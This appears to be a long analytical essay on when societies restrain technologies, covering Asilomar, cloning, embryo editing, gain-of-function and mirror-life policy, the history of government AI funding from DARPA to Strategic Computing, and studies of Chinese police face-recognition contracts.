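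The rules that followed had more force because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, made them a condition of its grants. Companies didn't have to comply but did anyway, by Grace's account more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. The feared organisms never appeared, and NIH relaxed the rules until they constrained very little by 2015. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the nearly fifty-year-old rules with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work.

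The scientists had mixed motives. Many wanted to regulate themselves before politicians did it for them. On the last night of the conference, a law professor explained who might be liable if recombinant DNA hurt somebody, which frightened his listeners into agreeing on recommendations the next day. According to one critical history, the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some participants were afraid to vote as they believed. Outsiders had little say except in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council imposed its own ban for several months and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

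All this cost very little money. Herbert Boyer, who co-invented the new methods, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and human insulin from modified bacteria reached American patients in the early 1980s. The moratorium delayed a few experiments by months, but it also led to work that few people would otherwise have done. Researchers bred weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, though these turned out hardier than hoped. Biologists who had never handled microbes learned to do so safely.

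### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in 1998, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The US Congress debated several bills but never passed a national ban, which left the matter to the states.

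In almost thirty years nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Researchers wanted cloned human embryos mainly as a source of stem cells, which can grow into other tissues. From 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan showed how to make similar cells from ordinary adult ones, and much of the field moved to his method. This substitute for the medically valuable part of cloning came from research that the bans did not cover. Animal cloning continued at firms that clone dogs, horses and cattle. The income forgone was what fertility clinics could have earned from people unable to have a genetic child in any other way. It was probably modest, since most patients had cheaper and safer options.

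### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. When the editing tool CRISPR made this practical in the 2010s, many European countries already prohibited it under a 1997 convention. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials. China had ministerial rules against heritable editing, but no serious penalties for breaking them. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed with such editing before the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

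He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead regardless, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China added the offence to its criminal code in 2021. Prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, but no treaty followed.

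So a professional norm failed to restrain one determined person with a small team and fairly cheap equipment. But nobody raced to catch up with him. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to do the same, Russia's health ministry called it premature. No other scientist has announced such a birth. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and, in her view, it would make them more competitive.

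Most of the money went into editing the cells of living patients, whose children do not inherit the change. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. Parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, so the ban has cost the industry little so far. That could change, because in 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research on editing embryos.

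### Are the benefits of cloning too slow to count?

Barnett and colleagues don't count human cloning as a test of their claim, because even perfected cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. This is right for states. A government that cloned its best engineers would wait more than twenty years for the first clones to start work, and its rivals would have plenty of time to respond.

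A clinic, however, collects its fee at the time of treatment. If quick private profit were enough to produce a technology, some clinic in a country without a ban should have offered cloning by now. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the product was terrible. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds. But human cloning stayed terrible partly because nobody could run the trials that would have improved it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the same pattern in nuclear power. Regulation and public opposition from about 1970 meant fewer new plants, so builders learned less about making them cheaply.

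Cloning is therefore weak evidence for either side, because there was so little to lose by giving it up. Vaccine research provides a harder test. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The research group AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month earlier. That would have saved thousands of lives and between billions and trillions of dollars. Researchers ran no challenge trials of covid vaccines until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, partly because ethics boards get the blame if a volunteer dies but hardly any for deaths caused by delay.

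The benefit here was large and immediate, yet the research was still held back. But a vaccine maker could have kept little of that benefit for itself, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation. The Mechanize condition should therefore include who collects the gain as well as how soon it comes. In that respect, AI is closer to the Genentech case than to a challenge trial, because a developer can charge for a better model at once.

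### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more dangerous, to learn how natural outbreaks might develop. After two such experiments on bird flu caused alarm, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for sixty days, then kept the pause going for a year. In October 2014 the White House suspended new federal funding for such research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, though officials later exempted roughly half. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review proposals one by one. During the pause, researchers could still develop vaccines and monitor natural strains, and the paused projects had no product to sell.

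Restrictions then tightened after the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", work that gives a pathogen harmful new properties. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the order stopped 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

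*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the funding ban permanent for seven kinds of work, which it says should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Borderline projects may still receive funding after an independent review. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

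The policy has much less control over privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that the United States had no overarching biosafety law and that federal rules generally did not cover it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) cites an acknowledgment in the new policy that only further legislation could stop all such work. The next president could also easily withdraw a ban that rests on an executive order.

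Critics worry most about which research the policy covers. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as warning that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. But in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. The 40 suspended projects, which Huxiu reports will stay suspended, support the critics. If half of them concerned a slow and treatable disease, officials stopped much work that had little connection to the pandemics they feared. A ban on a dangerous AI capability would face the same difficulty, since researchers often cannot tell in advance what a new method will make possible.

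### Mirror life

Proteins, DNA and many other molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite set. None exists, but scientists were working towards one until recently. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two grants totaling nearly $4 million for the design and construction of mirror cells. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, one hope was that companies could grow mirror bacteria in tanks to produce drugs.

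In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and spread through the environment. Some of them had hoped to create such organisms but changed their minds while analysing the risks for a 299-page technical report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group thought the capability was at least a decade away, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they did not believe anyone was still actively trying to create mirror bacteria. Chemists continue to make individual mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs, so researchers have kept much of the field's medical value.

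The warning was not binding, but the American policy of July 2026 turned it into a funding rule. Wain-Hobson found the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote to the policy's list of prohibited work. According to Huxiu, no government has yet outlawed creating them, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

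Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that creating mirror life could become possible within a few decades. They write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that others might try because they reject the warnings or imagine they could control it as a weapon. Prevention has to come before the first organism is created, because it may be too late to contain mirror life afterwards. They recommend that the United States approach China first, and that it renounce mirror life even if it suspects somebody else of pursuing it. They argue that a pact among American allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

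The decision not to build mirror bacteria is the clearest case here of a change in the direction of research. Experts gave up a goal they had wanted to pursue and moved to other work because an argument persuaded them, before any accident had happened. It is also the least tested case, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the two years since, and we will learn much more about the norm once somebody can.

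### How common is restraint?

Two researchers have tried to find out how often people hold back from developing a technology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that we underestimate restraint because we remember the weapons that states built far better than the plans they dropped. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, as well as nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment. Grace's shorter list includes work of obvious value. From the 1970s until the 2000s, for example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

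The lists don't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went on to develop. Many of the cases also need more investigation. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, which is ordinary prudence. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials as investigated cases, and human genetic engineering as merely plausible. The surveys do refute the idea that someone always builds a valuable technology promptly.

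In the cases Maas studied, projects were easier to stop when they had a long and uncertain path with nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker in AI. Language models, for example, don't meet the first condition, because each generation earns money that helps pay for the next.

### Does the Asilomar precedent transfer to AI?

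Participants and historians disagree about why Asilomar worked. Grace emphasises informal pressure among scientists, which produced full compliance before any funder required it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom she cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder today because the field was small then, and competition and commercial pressure have since grown. Berg said that Congress lost interest in banning the research once people saw its commercial prospects. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved, which is no longer possible for frontier AI.

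Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore also credited their decision to discuss only scientific questions. They excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and thought the method unsuitable for disputes about values. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised this exclusion because it left out how companies or armies might use the technology. The same line would be hard to draw in AI, where many objections concern jobs and military power. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a set of principles, but the principles were not binding and stopped no experiments.

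In some respects AI should be easier to restrain than biology. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, at enormous cost and in data centres that are hard to hide, whereas He Jiankui edited embryos with a small team. It is harder to tell what a data centre is being used for, and AI Impacts notes that one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. One violation of the rule on embryo editing affected a few children and did not undo the norm, but AI Impacts adds that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, even the level of compliance achieved in nuclear power would not be enough.

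Profit and military value make research harder to restrain in AI than in biology. Doubts about the usefulness of biological weapons made it easier for most states to renounce them in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union still ran a large secret programme. Armies have many uses for AI that do not endanger their own side as biological weapons can.

The biggest practical difference between biology and AI may be who funds the research. NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules because nearly every American biologist needed its grants, and the bans on pathogen and mirror-life research depend on the same kind of leverage. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted similar influence would have to control something else they cannot do without, such as computing power, or become a large enough customer to set conditions.

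## Governments as funders of AI research, from the 1960s to now

From the 1960s to the 1980s, governments had about as much power over academic AI researchers as NIH had over biologists. In the United States, federal money made up the vast majority of university research funds in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A government that provides most of the funding can stop some lines of research and start others, but making a favoured line succeed is much harder, as American, British and Japanese officials found between 1969 and 1993.

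### The Mansfield Amendment

AI began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and IBM and Bell Laboratories helped to organise it. IBM soon lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report argued against broad support for AI. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the main funder after it opened a computing office in 1962. It gave most of the money to a few universities and asked for little in return. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University as recalling that it "was our money now to go do what we wanted with". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one ARPA project had $2.3 million a year, about a third of which went to AI.

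Congress tightened the terms of military research funding in November 1969, when the Vietnam War had made many Americans suspicious of military influence on universities. An amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield allowed the Defense Department to pay for basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

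At first this changed the paperwork more than the research. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, recalled that the AI submissions to Congress emphasised possible impact over theory. The National Research Council found that the money going to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell.

The research changed more after George Heilmeier became director of DARPA (formerly ARPA) in 1975. For every proposal, he asked what would count as success and what the milestones were. In the early 1970s, the computing office had spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research. Under Heilmeier, the proportions roughly reversed, while the office's total funding stayed flat. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and into projects such as a simulated naval command centre.

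DARPA also stopped funding speech recognition for a while. In 1971 Roberts had committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program may have met the target, but nobody had settled in advance how to test the programs, and DARPA cancelled a planned second five-year phase.

Two doctoral students on the Carnegie Mellon project, James and Janet Baker, calculated which words were likely to follow one another, while others gave their programs rules of grammar and facts about the speaker. Most AI researchers there thought the Bakers' approach eccentric. DARPA paid for the beginning of this work and then withdrew, but IBM, which the Bakers joined in 1975, was willing to pay for more of it. In 1982 they founded their own company, Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program with a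 vocabulary of 23,000 words in 1997. DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 and later gave Dragon several contracts.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, university scientists depended mainly on the Science Research Council for funding, and the council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. It asked for advice from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill described his report as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and consulting researchers.

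In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) approved of automation for particular practical tasks and of computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about work that aimed to connect the two, above all general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program choosing among ten actions at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Researchers hoped that rules of thumb would reduce the search, but Lighthill thought these worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

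The American computer scientist John McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. McCarthy had a laboratory to defend, but his complaint was fair. Lighthill was right about the search programs of his day, though, and within a few years many AI researchers were building the narrow, knowledge-heavy systems that his argument supported.

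The sums were small by American standards, but British researchers had few other funders. The council cut its support, and the robotics group at Edinburgh suffered most. Its robot, Freddy, could already assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. AI research survived in a handful of universities. The cuts lasted about a decade, until the government started the Alvey programme in 1983. The government put about £200 million into advanced computing through the programme, and companies added about £150 million. AI was one of its main subjects, but it was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because that name was more respectable.

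The Lighthill report's influence abroad is doubtful. One historian cited by the National Research Council thought the report, together with an American review, turned DARPA away from robotics. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said it had no effect on the United States. Heilmeier wanted military results and would probably have cut robotics even without the report.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

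Britain returned to funding AI research largely because of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. The government spent roughly 54 billion yen (about $400 million) on it.

The planners committed early to one method, logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules. Given that Hanako is Ken's mother and Ken is Yuki's father, and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can work out that Hanako is Yuki's grandmother. The project's engineers wanted to do this very fast, on special machines with many processors running at once. A new institute in Tokyo borrowed young engineers from the large electronics companies, and many of them had to learn logic programming from scratch.

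The engineers built the machines, the largest with 512 processors, and designed new programming languages for them. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy special ones. The project's computers never conversed or translated as planned, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The companies that had lent engineers to the project went on selling conventional computers.

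The Japanese government redirected dozens of engineers for ten years, but most of the change ended with the project. The project may have had more effect on research in other countries. Roland and Shiman write that many in the US Congress found the Japanese plans more alarming than the Soviet threat, and American computer scientists used that fear to ask for money.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, spending slightly over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. It commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history but withdrew its support before they finished. Roland and Shiman found better documents in former employees' attics and garages than in the agency's own files.

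Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together until they produced what he called machine intelligence. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. They therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy.

The money expanded the field quickly. Federal spending on AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share spent on applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. By DARPA's own estimate, the programme had helped about a hundred people complete doctorates in computer science by then.

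The defence company Martin Marietta built the vehicle. Its timetable caused trouble, because it had to perform in public on fixed dates and so the engineers used methods they already trusted instead of the new ones that the programme was paying universities to invent. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a test road, faster than DARPA had asked, and steered round plastic dustbins. But Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques. The army showed little interest, and one officer pointed out that such a large, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on it. The navy, by contrast, used its battle-planning system, which it had been closely involved in from the start.

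The programme also invested heavily in expert systems, software that applies rules collected from human specialists. Researchers wanted a general version that could handle any subject, but could not get its parts to work together. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, said that pursuing AI with existing methods was like rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do. Within two years he had cut the AI and robotics budget from $47 million to less than $31 million.

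He moved the programme towards computers with thousands of processors, which had more military and scientific uses than AI alone. DARPA bought many of them from a young company called Thinking Machines. They were very hard to program, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Firms that made special computers for AI software had already collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose workstations ran it well enough.

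Work on speech and language, however, met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker with 95 per cent accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker did. A planning program called DART helped the army move troops and equipment in the Gulf War of 1991. A former DARPA director, who was not a neutral judge, said that DART had justified all the agency's spending on AI up to then.

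Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go". The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen reviewed their book in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*. He noted that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support, and wondered what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead. But Berners-Lee worked at CERN, which European governments fund, and the web depended on Internet protocols that Kahn had helped to design at DARPA in the 1970s. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against large plans with a fixed goal than against public money.

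### How neural networks survived

None of the large programmes of the early 1980s was built around neural networks, the method that now dominates AI and is used in today's language models. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections.

The US Navy paid for one of the first neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that the simplest networks could not make some basic distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Networks with more layers could, but nobody had a good way to train them. American funders already preferred programs that manipulated symbols and rules, and they gave neural networks little money for more than a decade. Roland and Shiman write that the Strategic Computing program discounted neural networks.

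A few researchers kept working on neural networks in places where they did not need DARPA's approval. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, published an image-recognition network from which many later ones descend. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh while Lighthill was writing his report, then moved to California. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers. Yann LeCun used it at Bell Laboratories to read handwritten numbers on cheques. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto entered a network in an image-recognition contest, and it got about 15 per cent of the images wrong, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Companies began hiring neural network researchers almost immediately.

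Neural networks survived with government help. American military agencies paid for some of the work in the 1980s, and Schwartz himself started a small programme on neural models. DARPA had supported Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vans alongside the Martin Marietta vehicle. The vans later used neural networks, and one reached 62 miles an hour on a highway. From 2004, a research institute with Canadian government money supported Hinton's circle. These small grants came from several sources, so no single official could have cancelled them all.

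We can't tell how long the years of neglect delayed progress. The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest ran on graphics chips made for video games and learned from more than a million labelled photographs from the Internet. No AI funder could have bought either in 1975. More money would have produced better theory and more trained people, and perhaps brought the breakthrough forward by some years, but hardly by decades.

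A government's power to stop research therefore depended on how many other funders there were. British robotics had almost none and was set back a decade. Speech recognition was set back much less because IBM also funded it. Governments were better at starting research than at stopping it. Without ARPA, the university departments that trained most early AI researchers would have been much smaller, since IBM had already lost interest.

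A more recent success came from a prize. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert, and none got further than about seven miles. A year later five finished the course. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit these races with the first self-driving cars, and another DARPA project with Apple's Siri. All three had worked at DARPA, but others give the same account of the cars, and Google hired people from the races for its self-driving project. The races are the best example of public money changing what a company pursued. DARPA set the problem and left the method open, and it was lucky that sensors and computers had become good enough by then.

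### Public budgets and company spending

Governments now pay for a much smaller share of the field. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compared the $1.5 billion that American agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021 with more than $340 billion that industry spent worldwide. The paper reported that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

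The gap in research spending is smaller than the gap between those totals, because the industry figure includes much besides research. More recent figures have the same problem. Quartz reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but that is money investors put into companies for any purpose. (The Chinese figure also leaves out state investment funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.) Capital expenditure isn't research spending either. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it each year, mostly for buildings and chips, and much of that equipment serves customers.

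US government agencies outside defence spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. OpenAI alone reportedly spent more than twice that, $6.7 billion, on research and development in the first half of 2025. Counting military AI research would narrow the gap, but some of it is secret.

Companies also produce nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to a university and five to joint work. The research group Epoch AI chose the 95 by hand, and a list of models leaves out universities' contributions to theory and methods. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, which makes it hard for publicly funded researchers to check the work, let alone extend it.

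Useful AI research is still possible on a small budget. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built a model that matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several tests despite being nearly 90 times smaller. Stanford HAI attributes this to carefully selecting and cleaning the training data. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million for open models of this kind, and Nvidia promised slightly more. Governments can afford research on data and efficiency, and any company can copy the results.

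### What public money now tries to start

The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories, train models on them and develop AI agents that help to run experiments in fields such as fusion and new materials. That December, the department announced more than $320 million in funding and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratories have scientific data that no company could collect, so the mission could well start research that would not otherwise happen. It is harder to say whether it changes the companies' own plans, because they were already working on AI for science. Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, for example, is several years older than the mission.

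Other programmes give researchers access to computers. Since 2024, the US National AI Research Resource has provided computing time, much of it donated by companies. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, enough to study existing models closely and to train modest ones. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Isambard-AI has around 0.03 per cent of it. Government grants for safety research are also small.

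In October 2026, 17 countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, describes it as an agenda for government AI research that covers computing, research integrity and access to data. Agreed priorities may help the countries share data and computers, but they concern government science and give frontier developers no particular reason to change their plans.

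There is little evidence so far that any of these programmes has changed what companies pursue, but public testing, an older and much cheaper method, did. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it and the National Bureau of Standards held annual tests in which every system did the same tasks. The National Research Council found that groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part, and that everyone quickly adopted whatever worked best. Critics complained that this narrowed the range of ideas, which implies that the tests steered research. A good public test of something that companies neglect could still steer their research, provided that their customers cared about the scores.

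## Police contracts and face recognition in China

DARPA's speech tests influenced companies that never took its money. A government can also influence companies by buying from them and by giving them data that nobody else can supply. Economists have measured both effects in China, where police forces buy face-recognition software from private firms and the firms can learn from video from street cameras.

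Developing face recognition requires enormous numbers of facial images, ideally of the same people filmed many times from different angles. A private firm cannot easily film a whole city, but the Chinese state does. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) quotes the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm as saying that the government was such firms' biggest source of data.

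### How police work can help a firm's other products

A police contract could easily reduce a firm's other work, because engineers who spend the year on a police system cannot spend it on a product for shops. Beraja and colleagues describe the trade-off with two equations, simplified here:

qc = Fc(dg, dp, s, nc)

qg = Fg(dg, dp, s, ng)

The firm's output of commercial software is qc, and its output of government software is qg. Government data (dg), private data (dp) and other shared inputs (s), such as software for managing large datasets, appear in both equations because using them for one product does not use them up. The firm has to divide only its engineers and equipment (n) between the two products. A contract therefore increases commercial output if the data and know-how it brings add more than the diverted engineers and equipment would have produced.

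A program that tracks a suspect across street cameras does much the same job as one that tracks a shopper through a store. A firm with a police contract can therefore reuse the trained algorithm even if it can't keep the police video. But the police data would add little if the firm could get equally good data elsewhere. In terms of directed technical change, the contract enlarges the market for face recognition, and the data add to the firm's accumulated knowledge.

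### Data-rich and data-scarce contracts

Firms that win police contracts tend to be older and better funded than firms that don't, so Beraja and colleagues compared the winners with one another. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The comparison covers the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a police force. They classed a contract as data-rich if the authorities in its prefecture (a city and its surroundings) had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. Of the 919 firms, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

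To measure innovation, Beraja and colleagues counted new software and major upgrades, which Chinese firms must register with a ministry. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. They compared how much each group's output changed after the contract, so a firm that had always produced a lot of software did not distort the result.

Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to about 1.9 more commercial products per firm than the data-scarce ones, an increase of 20 per cent on the pre-contract level. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The difference was about 1.0 after one year, fell to 0.5 at eighteen months and then grew. Firms with data-rich contracts also registered 2.9 more government products, so they did not develop the extra commercial products by doing less work for the police.

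Firms with data-scarce contracts also produced about 5.8 extra commercial products in the three years after winning them. The increase for firms with data-rich contracts was therefore about 7.7, and the additional data account for about a quarter of it. The rest could come from the contract money, a better reputation or ordinary growth.

Before the contracts, output in the two groups had followed similar trends. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the firms' age and funding, the value of the contract and local income, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. To check whether reputation explained the result, they looked at firms whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers should learn little about such a firm's quality from a further contract, but data-rich contracts still helped these firms more than data-poor ones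 did.

The study's weakest point is that Beraja and colleagues inferred firms' access to data from the number of cameras and did not observe which files the firms received. Police forces with many cameras may also be more demanding customers, although adjusting for the tasks in the contracts did not change the result. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72 per cent of the time. But stricter sorting made no difference, and random sorting errors would be more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

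### From unrest to police contracts

A companion paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why the police wanted the software. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or less than one extra contract. The police also bought more cameras.

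Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest and much higher in the quarter after it, which suggests that unrest led police to buy the software. But police might have bought it because they expected trouble, or fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and more money.

Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as a natural experiment. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a given city join in, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy face recognition. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures with unrest elsewhere on the same day. When they used only the unrest that these predicted, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate would be biased if bad weather changed police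 purchases in some other way, such as by damaging the local economy, but adjusting for local income and tax revenue hardly changed it.

The purchases seem to have helped the police limit unrest, which gave them a reason to keep buying. In prefectures where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more face-recognition technology, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Similar technology held by other public bodies had no clear effect.

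Firms released about ten more software products, about five of them commercial, in the two years after winning a police contract from a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. These figures are larger than the 1.9 in the earlier paper because they measure the whole effect of a contract, not just the benefit of more data. When Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather to identify places with unrest, the increase was about nine products, nearly four of them commercial. Firms with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that had won other government contracts in similar places.

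The weather helps to explain when police buy, but not which firms they choose, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contractors with firms that had won contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors' output rose by about ten products more than the other firms' did. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the difference to about four products. This smaller difference could be due to chance when they used observed unrest, but not when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it also means that much of the innovation may have come from the money and not from anything special about police work.

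### How much research changed direction

Both papers show that state demand produced more face-recognition software, but not what China would have developed without that demand. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that face-recognition firms without contracts suffered, but acknowledge they could not see whether other branches of AI lost money or researchers. Face recognition presumably gained a larger share of Chinese AI research, unless other branches grew just as much for other reasons.

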